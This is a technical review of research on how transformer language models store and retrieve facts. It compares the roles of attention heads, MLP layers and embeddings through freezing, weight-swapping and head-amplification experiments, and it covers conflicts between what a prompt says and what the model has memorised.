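Between the first snapshot and the finished model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads, which contribute across the whole sentence, increased from 94 to 233. Heads specific to the answers of one relation increased from 8 to 78, and heads specific to the answer of a single fact from 11 to 99. The model first reached 80% accuracy on questions about locations and sports after about 104 billion tokens of training text, and on questions about authors, directors and chief executives after 293 billion.

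Heads specific to one fact changed roles most often. From one snapshot to the next, such a head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive, while a general head had a 95% chance of staying general. The fact-specific heads in the last snapshot overlapped with those in the finished model by only about 20%, but the two were far apart in training, at 838 billion and about 2.7 trillion tokens.

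If a model keeps answering correctly while its fact-specific heads change, those heads are unlikely to be the only place where the facts are stored. Training may be changing which heads retrieve facts stored elsewhere, or it may keep rewriting the same mappings into different heads. The tracing method measures contributions during a run, so it can't show which of these is happening.

The MLP layers looked much steadier, but that may be an artefact. Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, as one unit and set a much higher threshold for counting it as active. They acknowledge that both choices could make MLP layers look more general than they are.

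According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), when a model continues training on new facts, its middle and deeper layers may learn to extract information from the subject's token before its lower layers start to enrich it.

Training can also improve a model's access to facts without repeating each one. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, proved this for a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. After the model learns facts from ordinary text, fine-tuning it on some of the subject–answer pairs can enable it to answer questions about the rest, provided the examples cover enough of the ways the original text expressed each relation. For example, fine-tuning on some countries' capitals can help the model give other countries' capitals, because those facts are already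 in its weights and it only has to learn how to retrieve them.

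## Freezing or swapping attention and MLP weights to see which part memorises

Causal tracing and attention knockout examine a model after training, which could have stored a fact in almost any of the weights. Researchers who control the training can freeze one part of a model and check whether the model still memorises. They can also swap one part between two trained copies and check which memories move with it. In most of these experiments, MLP layers do more of the memorising than attention layers. But attention layers can store facts too, and a model with no MLP layers can store about as much per parameter as an ordinary one if each fact appears often enough in training.

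Almost all the experiments use small models and random data. A model can't work out a random fact from other facts, so if it does better than chance, it must have memorised something.

### Models with parts left at random

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a small transformer. They trained all the weights in the standard version. In the frozen-MLP version, they left the MLP weights at their random initial values, and in the frozen query-key version, they did the same with the query and key matrices. The fourth version, MixiT (short for Mixing Transformer), has no queries or keys. Each of its heads mixes the positions using a random matrix that stays the same for every text.

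The value matrices still train in all four versions, so none of them rules out storage in attention. Only MixiT has a fixed attention pattern. Freezing the query and key matrices doesn't fix the pattern, because a head's scores also depend on the residual stream, which training can shape until random matrices give useful scores.

The memorisation task was a table of 262,144 keys (512 squared), each paired with a random value out of 512. It takes 9 bits to specify one of 512 values, so the team measured capacity as

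$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{\text{accuracy} \times 9 \times 512^2}{\text{number of trainable parameters}}$$

All four models had two layers, four heads per layer and the same width.

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
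| Frozen MLP layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

(The paper's prose swaps the figures for the frozen-MLP and frozen query-key models, but the accuracies and parameter counts agree with its table.)

Freezing the MLP layers reduced memorisation the most, even after adjusting for having half as many parameters to train. The true gap from the standard model may be wider, because that model had learned the whole table and might have had room for more. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are largely responsible for memorisation, but that attention contributes. Freezing the query and key matrices removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 points. Those matrices determine where a head attends, so training them may help mainly by giving the MLP layers inputs that are easier to tell apart.

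The frozen-MLP model is harder to interpret. It was right 19% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing, so it had memorised a good deal without training its MLP layers. Its attention layers may not have stored all of it. If the value and output matrices are as large as the query and key matrices, as is usual, attention accounts for only about a third of the model's trainable parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

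Measuring capacity by accuracy can also miss partial knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed every value down to five candidates and picks one at random. It is right 20% of the time, so the formula gives 1.8 bits per pair, although narrowing 512 options to five takes about 6.7 bits. The frozen-MLP model may therefore have stored more than 1.13 bits per parameter.

At larger sizes, the frozen query-key model and MixiT both memorised the whole table. Random attention therefore limits how much a model of a given size can memorise, but doesn't prevent memorisation.

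### Looking up an answer in the prompt

The ranking changes when the answer is in the prompt. In the retrieval task, each prompt lists up to 30 key–value pairs invented for that prompt, then repeats one key, and the model has to give the matching value. The standard and frozen-MLP models scored 100%, the frozen query-key model 97.01% and MixiT 11.24%. Picking one of the prompt's values at random would score about 13%, so MixiT had apparently not learned to look anything up.

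Transformers usually solve this task with induction heads. One head copies information about each token to the next position. A later head then attends to the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token there. That position depends on the prompt, so a fixed attention pattern can't work. The frozen query-key model formed induction heads despite its random matrices, but its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists got longer.

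The frozen-MLP model retrieved perfectly but memorised poorly, while MixiT memorised fairly well but couldn't retrieve. Together, these results are better evidence for a division of labour than either alone, because general damage to the model should have hurt both tasks.

Ordinary text requires both abilities. On Wikipedia text, the log perplexity (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token) was 2.78 for the standard model, 3.07 for the frozen query-key model and 3.73 for MixiT. Compared with the standard model, the probability given to the right token was typically about 25% lower for the frozen query-key model and 61% lower for MixiT. In classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews, however, MixiT scored 92.56% and the standard model 90.55%. This fits the earlier finding that text classifiers often do nearly as well with uniform attention.

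### Putting old MLP weights back

Another test uses a model that has forgotten something. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits to predict each bit from the ones before it. Some sequences appeared far more often than others. The tenth most common, for example, appeared a tenth as often as the most common.

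The swapping experiment used a model with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The model trained on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps, its weights were saved, and it then trained on a new set for another 40,000 steps. By the end, it recalled the second set and had forgotten the first. A hybrid model then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved before the switch. Without further training, its accuracy on the first set was above chance again.

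The saved MLP weights therefore made the difference. Recall was only partial, as expected, because the old MLP had been trained on the outputs of the old attention layer, and attention had kept training for 40,000 steps. The hybrid doesn't prove that the MLP held all of the information, because the newer attention weights could have kept traces of the first set that only the old MLP could use. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for the old attention weights with the new MLP, which would have been a useful check.

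Their other tests suggest that attention did something more general than store particular sequences. They gave the model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained simple classifiers to identify which sequence the model was processing. A classifier using the attention outputs was over 80% accurate early in training and kept improving. One using the MLP outputs stayed well below 50% and later got worse, presumably because the MLP has to produce the next bit rather than preserve the identity of the sequence. The heads also mostly attended to fixed positions, whatever the sequence, so the MLP could receive the same identifying bits at position 60 as at position 90.

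This seems to make new sequences easier to memorise. Every 50 steps, the team copied the model, froze the copy's attention and trained only its MLP on new sequences. The longer the original had trained, the more accurate the copy became within 1,000 steps, especially in larger models. They call the general effect, in which memorising one set of sequences makes a model faster at memorising the next, meta-memorisation. After the switch to new data, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences after seeing them once.

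Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training never learned the sequences, but this doesn't show that attention stores them. Without attention, the MLP receives only the current bit and its position, and about half of all sequences have the same bit at that position. The MLP therefore has too little information to identify the sequence and recall the rest. The same problem arose when Choe and colleagues blocked early attention in Qwen models.

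In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to use an MLP that already stored a set of facts, then replaced the whole MLP with one that stored different facts. Without further training, the transformer produced the new facts accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the MLP scored twice as high as editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT.

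The swap worked well partly because the team had assigned the facts to the MLP from the start. It shows that a transformer can use an MLP as a replaceable memory, but ordinary training may not produce such a clean division. Dugan and colleagues also found that MLPs that stored more facts per parameter were harder for the transformer to use. In such an MLP, a small change in the input can change the output a lot, so the attention layer has to supply a more exact input. An MLP can therefore hold a fact that the rest of the model can't reliably access.

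### Training one part and freezing the rest

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) started with the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, which had already learned ordinary language. They continued training it on its original data, but inserted passages published after that data was collected. They then measured how many tokens of a passage the model could reproduce exactly.

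Huang, Yang and Potts trained only the MLP weights in one experiment, which make up 35% of the model, and only the attention weights in another, which make up 17%. With a passage inserted once every 10,000 training examples, the model that trained only its MLP layers reproduced 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trained model. With a passage inserted once every 50,000 examples, neither restricted model memorised it. Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for memorising text word for word, while the model can largely reuse the attention it learned from general language.

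The 80% figure supports the point about reuse, because the frozen heads had not been trained on the passages. Calling the MLPs "strictly necessary" is too strong, because attention had half as many parameters to train and the experiment tested only two repetition frequencies. With more repetition, training attention might also have been enough.

Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary training changes both the attention and MLP weights. They compared a model trained on data that included the inserted passages with a control trained on almost the same data without them. When they copied one layer's output from the first model into the control, the control sometimes produced the next memorised token. They then copied only the layer's input and used the control's own weights to compute the output. In most attention and MLP layers, this kept more than half of the effect, even though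 the control's weights had never been trained on the passage. In MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, it kept only around 30%. The team thinks these layers probably store memorised information.

Word-for-word memorisation also involves less storage than it seems to. The control model predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens just because they were likely continuations.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, did the reverse, fixing the facts in an MLP layer and training only attention. Their task gives two examples and a question, such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" The model has to name the relation first, then the answer. Given any two parts of a fact, the MLP returns the third. In their theoretical analysis, training can change only how much attention each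 position in the prompt receives, so it can't teach the model any new facts.

They prove that the model learns the task from very few examples, and in practice eight were often enough. The trained model gives equal weight to the two members of a pair, but different weights to the two pairs. The reason follows from the MLP's design. Let $p$ be the weight on each of "Einstein" and "Germany", and $q$ the weight on each of "Newton" and "England". The MLP squares the strength of each match, so the right relation scores

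$$(p+p)^2 + (q+q)^2 = 4p^2 + 4q^2$$

while a wrong relation that links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany scores $2(p+q)^2$. If the two relations agree about everyone else, the right one is ahead by $2(p-q)^2$. With equal weights they tie, although the MLP stores exactly the same facts. In this model, training attention improves access and nothing else. The team found similar patterns when the MLP had learned its facts through training.

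### How a single matrix can store facts

These results do not rule out storage in attention. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that either the attention or the MLP weights can store a set of facts if they have enough parameters. Their proof treats weight matrices as associative memories, which return a stored output when given the matching input.

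Suppose we want a matrix to turn each input vector $e_x$ into an output vector $u_{f(x)}$ that stands for the right answer. We can add up one product for each association:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

If the input vectors have length 1, multiplying the matrix by one of them gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from the other associations. Random vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular, so each $e_{x'} \cdot e_x$ is small and the right answer usually scores highest. Exactly perpendicular vectors would remove the interference, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. If some interference is acceptable, a $d \times d$ matrix can store roughly $d^2$ associations, about one per parameter up to logarithmic factors. An MLP layer with $m$ slots can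 store roughly $md$. ROME treats an MLP matrix as this kind of memory when it attaches a new output to a subject's key.

The product $W_O W_V$ in an attention head is also a matrix that turns an input into an output, so a head can serve as an associative memory too. Nichani and colleagues show this with a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. The prompt contains a subject and a relation hidden among meaningless tokens, and the model has to give the attribute. They construct two sets of weights that solve the task perfectly.

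In the attention-only version, the query and key matrices make the heads attend only to the subject and the relation. The value and output matrices then map the subject to all of its attributes and the relation to all of its possible answers. Only the right answer gets support from both, much as in the trained models that Chughtai and colleagues studied. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer.

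In the MLP version, the same heads find the subject and the relation, but their value and output matrices pass both on unchanged. The MLP receives the sum of the two vectors and returns the attribute. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, the MLP needs roughly $SR$ parameters, one for each fact.

The two versions answer every prompt identically, and blocking attention to the subject would break both. But one stores the facts in attention, while the other uses attention only to access them.

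The team also trained models of different shapes on 1,024 facts. They could make the MLP smaller and the attention layer larger while keeping accuracy close to 100%. They couldn't shrink attention indefinitely, since it still has to pick out the subject and the relation. For models of many shapes, the number of facts they could store was roughly proportional to their total parameter count, which suggests that training can use both attention and the MLP to store facts at once.

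Nichani and colleagues also worked out the order in which a simplified attention-only model learns facts. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers fit each relation and ignores the subject. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country. It later learns to use the subject too.

These constructions prove what is possible but don't describe trained weights. Dugan and colleagues designed an MLP memory that, in their tests, needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier MLP construction. Ordinarily trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer still.

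### Language models without MLP layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested storage in attention by training GPT-2-style models on invented biographies. Each gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, they measured capacity as

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

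Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure the model's remaining uncertainty about names and attributes. Unlike accuracy, this measure counts partial knowledge. Perfect recall of one person's attributes counts as about 47.6 bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, models from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold nearly four million biographies. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Most of the knowledge was also usable, since a model fine-tuned to answer questions about half of the people could usually answer questions about the others.

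They then shrank the MLP layers to a quarter of their size, or removed them entirely. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, neither change affected how many bits the model stored per parameter. With 100 appearances, shrinking the MLP layers still made almost no difference, but removing them cut capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

Removing the MLP layers reduced the model's total capacity but not its capacity per parameter. In a standard GPT-2 layer, the MLP has about twice as many parameters as attention, so removing it leaves about a third of the layer's parameters and, at the same capacity per parameter, about a third of its capacity. The experiment shows that attention can store facts roughly as efficiently as a whole transformer does, given enough repetition, but not that it does so when MLP layers are available.

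Allen-Zhu and Li think attention layers probably store facts too, because they are comparable in size to MLP layers. A rough calculation supports this. If a model stores 2 bits per parameter overall and only its MLP layers hold facts, those layers must store about 3 bits per parameter, ignoring the embeddings. None of Allen-Zhu and Li's GPT-2 models stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter overall. But Dong and colleagues trained a two-layer model that stored at least 2.98, so an MLP layer may be able to store 3.

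They also report that removing the last layer from a model near its capacity often destroyed much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks. The result could mean that each fact is spread over several layers, or that the last layer helps the model access facts stored lower down.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results seem to conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, whose frozen-MLP model stored much less per parameter than their standard one. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues trained their memorisation models for 10,000 steps, so each pair appeared only about 10 to 40 times if they used the batch sizes listed for this task (256 to 1,024 examples). Allen-Zhu and Li also found that MLP layers matter more when facts are rare. Freezing an MLP also differs from removing it, because a frozen MLP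 still adds the output of its random weights to the residual stream, and the trained parts have to compensate for that output.

### Facts in the embeddings

Published capacity estimates vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues, who trained GPT-style models, also on random sequences. The studies differ in data, training time and what they count as memorised, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

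Basareh and colleagues also question whether capacity is proportional to size. They trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts and looked for the narrowest model that could learn every fact in a set. They searched extensively for good training settings and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Statistical tests rejected the other forms of growth they tried, including a power law. The number of parameters in the attention and MLP layers is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so it also grew much more slowly than the number of facts. They attribute the proportional growth in earlier studies to too little training and tuning.

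This count leaves out the embedding table, which in their experiments grows with the number of facts. Every random fact adds information the model must store, and a weight can hold only a limited number of bits. As the number of facts grows, attention and MLP layers that barely grow can't hold them all, so most of the information must end up in the embeddings. Nichani and colleagues kept their embeddings random and fixed, which forced their models to store facts in the attention and MLP layers. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

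When Dong and colleagues froze the MLP layers, the embeddings could still learn. An experiment that freezes either attention or the MLPs and credits everything the model learns to the other may overlook what the embeddings learned.

### From small models to large ones

The small models differ from large language models in ways that affect where they store facts. In a one-layer model, attention acts once, before the MLP, so it can supply the MLP's input but can't use its output. In a deep model, most MLP layers have attention layers after them, and the heads in those layers read subject representations to which earlier layers have added information. The heads in GPT-2 XL that map "iPod" to "Apple" are among these later heads. A one-layer experiment therefore can't show how training would divide facts between early MLP layers and later heads.

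Random facts also lack the regularities of real ones. Guessing that someone named Sven is Swedish works for many people, but no rule connects a random key to its value. Basareh and colleagues found that even their tiny models stored more facts when the facts had structure, such as a relation that held in both directions. Real facts may therefore take up less space than random ones, and training may put the regularities and the exceptions in different places.

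Some facts appear far more often than others in real training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large web crawl could present the capital of the United States a million times, while many other facts appear only a few times. Text that contains little worth learning can also reduce how much a model stores from the rest. When seven eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of people who hardly ever reappeared, the models' capacity for the remaining biographies, which still appeared 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

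The Pythia experiment comes closest to a real language model, because its heads had learned from ordinary text before the team froze them. But the model had only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured word-for-word recall of passages, not knowledge of facts. A more direct test would freeze only the value and output matrices of a larger pretrained model, then teach it new facts in varied wording. If it learned as many facts as a model with nothing frozen, those matrices would not be needed to store new facts. If it learned fewer, researchers would still have to check whether freezing the matrices had limited storage or only limited the information that reached the MLP layers.

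## Amplifying attention when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact

A prompt can contain a false answer that competes with the one stored in the model's weights. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can continue with the memorised "Apple" or copy "Google" from the first sentence. Induction heads, the copying heads described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), make "Google" more likely.

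Whether a model gives the prompt's answer or the memorised one depends partly on how well it learned the fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models followed false claims about a country's capital less often if the country was common in training text. Larger models also followed them less often overall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts that make both answers relevant. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the facts it had learned least firmly, and 53.8% of the time for those it had learned most firmly.

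Several teams have tried to tip this balance by amplifying a few attention heads or attention weights, leaving the model's parameters alone.

### Turning one head up or down

Yu and colleagues made 62,992 prompts by pairing every country with the capitals of the others. Each prompt states that a country has the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, then asks for that country's capital. In this example, "Warsaw" is the memorised answer, like "Apple" in the iPhone prompt, and "London" is the prompt's answer, like "Google".

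They used direct logit attribution on 200 of these prompts to find heads that consistently favoured one answer. A memory head favours the memorised answer, and an in-context head favours the prompt's. They then picked one head of each kind and multiplied its value vectors by a number $\alpha$, which scales everything the head copies:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O\,(\alpha\, W_V x_j) = \alpha\, h_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 for a memory head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b had the strongest effect. With this change, the model switched to the prompt's answer on more than 80% of 100 tuning prompts that it had answered from memory. On the full set of 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

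A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the score of "Warsaw", a multiplier of −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4. Other parts of the model may therefore still be raising the score of "Warsaw" while the reversed head cancels their effect.

Bringing back the memorised answer was harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough for this, since earlier work had traced facts to MLP layers. Turning up the in-context head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt by about 12 percentage points.

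The memory head is also narrower than its name suggests. The team decomposed the product of its value and output matrices and found that many of the words promoted by the strongest components were geographical. The head may therefore contribute little to answering who developed the iPhone. When the team applied the same heads and multipliers to CounterFact, the model gave both the memorised answer and the prompt's answer less often, and other answers more often.

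### Why more attention to "Google" favours "Apple"

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used the iPhone prompt and thousands of others built in the same form from CounterFact. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the prompt's answer scored higher than the memorised one in 96% of 10,000 cases.

Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, strongly favoured the true answer over the prompt's. Together they supplied almost 70% of all the head contributions in that direction. Both attended mainly to "Google", rather than copying "Apple" from "iPhone", where earlier layers have gathered facts about the subject. They raised the score of "Apple" less than the average for their layers, and helped the true answer mainly by lowering the score of "Google". They lowered it more than any other heads did, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average across the prompts.

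Oddly, then, making these heads attend more to "Google" should produce more answers of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last token to "Google" by 5 in each of the two GPT-2 heads, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing the two heads cut the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying three such weights by 5 raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

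In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already worked out what the layer 10 head does on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, so the model predicts "war" instead.

Their evidence comes partly from the head's weights. They gave the head a query that represented a prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the same token. They also tested how attending to a token changes the output, and for 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most.

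To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own score. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's predictions across a large sample of web text. They don't explain exactly when the suppression switches on or how strong it will be.

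Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. If we remove the heads that copy "Google", the suppressing heads suppress it less, so its score falls by less than the copying heads had contributed. When researchers removed the main copying heads in a test where GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

### Amplifying a head and redirecting it

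Multiplying an attention weight after the softmax redirects the head's attention but also makes the head stronger. The other weights don't shrink to compensate, so the weights no longer add up to 1.

In this invented example, a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.4 to "Google" and 0.1 to the rest. Attending to "Google" with a weight of 1 would lower that word's score by 5, and attending elsewhere has no effect. Without this head, "Google" would score 20 and "Apple" 14. The table compares four ways of changing the head.

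| Change | Weight on "Google" | Sum of the weights | Final score of "Google" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1 | 18 |
| Weight on "Google" multiplied by 5, then all weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 16.2 |
| All attention moved to "Google" | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Weight on "Google" multiplied by 5 after the softmax | 2 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Value vectors multiplied by 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 |

Here, redirecting the head can't make "Apple" outscore "Google", because a weighted average can lower the score of "Google" by 5 at most. Ortu and colleagues' intervention exceeds that limit by giving "Google" an attention weight of 2, which no softmax could produce, so it amplifies the head as well as redirecting it.

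Scaling the value vectors, as Yu and colleagues did, doesn't change where the head attends, only how much it copies. The last two rows have the same result because this head copies nothing that matters from other tokens. A real head may copy something that does, and scaling its value vectors would multiply those contributions too. The 50% success rate in GPT-2 is therefore evidence of what these heads can do when amplified, not of what a different attention pattern could do at normal strength.

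Amplification also has a limit. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a range of multipliers. A multiplier of 10 produced slightly more true answers than 5, but at 100 only 70 of the 10,000 answers were true. The choice of heads matters too, because when they amplified randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to 10, the model still mostly gave the prompt's answer.

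### Replications in 2025

Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or copying in general. They changed the false statement to a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and amplified the same heads. GPT-2's share of right answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also". Amplification should have done little harm if the heads responded only to false claims, so the heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false.

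This also means that suppressing "Google" doesn't guarantee "Apple", because the model outputs whichever word has the next-highest score. This is hard to see in many of the dataset's prompts because the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found such hints in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of cases with a hint but only 23% of those without. In 45% of the cases without a hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one in the prompt. The iPhone prompt has no hint, so it belongs to this harder group. Pythia-6.9B did somewhat better on that group, where amplification raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

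Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had reported keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false sentence is absent. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met that condition, compared with 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia. For almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was not the model's first choice even without the false sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues built a properly filtered set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2, and the main effect remained. Multiplying the two weights by 5 raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

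The effect also depends heavily on the wording. GPT-2 seems to finish a repeated sentence without treating "Redefine" as an instruction. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced that word with "Fact Check", true answers became even rarer, at 3.4%. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases without any change to its attention. This worked about as well as amplifying the heads.

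Combining the question with the amplified heads suppresses the prompt's answer much more than it improves recall. Across 4,329 prompts, the model gave the prompt's answer 175 times, down from 2,171, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 prompts got some third answer. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% true answers for this condition, but they exclude the third answers. The figure is about 64% when every prompt is counted.

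Changing the sentence structure has a similar effect. Campregher and colleagues tried prompts that introduce the subject separately, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", before the usual "iPhone was developed by". With these prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 22% of cases, and in 77% when they multiplied the two weights by 5. Induction heads probably have a weaker match here because the final sentence no longer repeats an earlier one word for word.

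### Memory heads and in-context heads in larger models

Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly promoted the prompt's answer, while many heads each weakly promoted the true one. Disabling the first head or amplifying the two strongest heads promoting the true answer raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. They caution that the logit lens may have missed the important heads, since it is less reliable in some models.

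Another method does find specialised heads in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) traced each answer backward through the network to estimate how much every head contributed. They compared the heads' contributions when the model had to follow a false passage with their contributions when it had to answer from memory. They labelled the 100 heads whose contributions most favoured the passage "in-context heads" and the 100 whose contributions most favoured memory "parametric heads", another name for memory heads.

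Removing 20 of the model's 1,024 heads, all of one kind, cut correct answers on the matching task by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of passage. Removing random heads made little difference. Removing the parametric heads slightly improved the model's use of false passages, as we'd expect if the two sources compete. But removing the in-context heads also made answers from memory less accurate, because some of them process the question. In the iPhone prompt, such a head might carry "developed by" to the last position, and the model needs that information to answer either "Apple" or "Google". These heads were most active in the middle layers, while the heads that copy an answer from the passage were most active in later layers.

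Kahardipraja and colleagues describe the parametric heads as storing knowledge about people and things. To test this, they saved the heads' outputs while the model read a statement about one person, then inserted them into a question about someone else. Llama gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% when the outputs came from random heads. The outputs carried information about the first person, but the heads could have obtained it from vectors that MLP layers had already enriched. The team leaves open how these heads interact with MLP layers.

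A head's role can also change with the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They selected the four whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. When a whole paragraph supported the false claim, removing two of those four lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. In an iPhone prompt, such a head would make "Apple" more likely when one sentence names Google as the maker, but make "Google" more likely when a whole paragraph does.

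The effects of removing several useful heads don't necessarily add up either. In a test with false paragraphs, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model in which the first head helps the second find the word to copy. If we remove the first, the second stops copying and recalls the stored fact instead. Both look like copying heads when tested separately, but removing both also prevents the recall.

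The solution is to run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few chosen heads without any intervention. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, with positive scaling for some heads and negative for others. The copies therefore reflect what each head did before the intervention disturbed it.

### Whether the stored answer was there throughout

With this method, Gemma-2b recovered most of the facts that false prompts had displaced. The table shows the percentage of true answers for three of the six kinds of fact that Li and colleagues tested. They chose the heads using only prompts about capitals.

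| Fact | No false claim | False sentence | False sentence, heads adjusted | False paragraph | False paragraph, heads adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 94.1 | 15.1 | 95.1 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
| An athlete's sport | 93.4 | 18.1 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 91.9 |
| A company's founder | 47.0 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 43.2 |

This is better evidence than the GPT-2 results that the model already contained the facts. Guessing among the remaining answers once the false one is suppressed can't explain 95% accuracy on capitals, because there are too many cities to choose from. The true answers didn't come from the prompts, which contained false claims, and the intervention didn't change any weights. Accuracy also recovers only to roughly its level without a false claim in the prompt, which is just 47% for founders. If the adjusted heads had supplied new information, accuracy could have risen well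 above that level.

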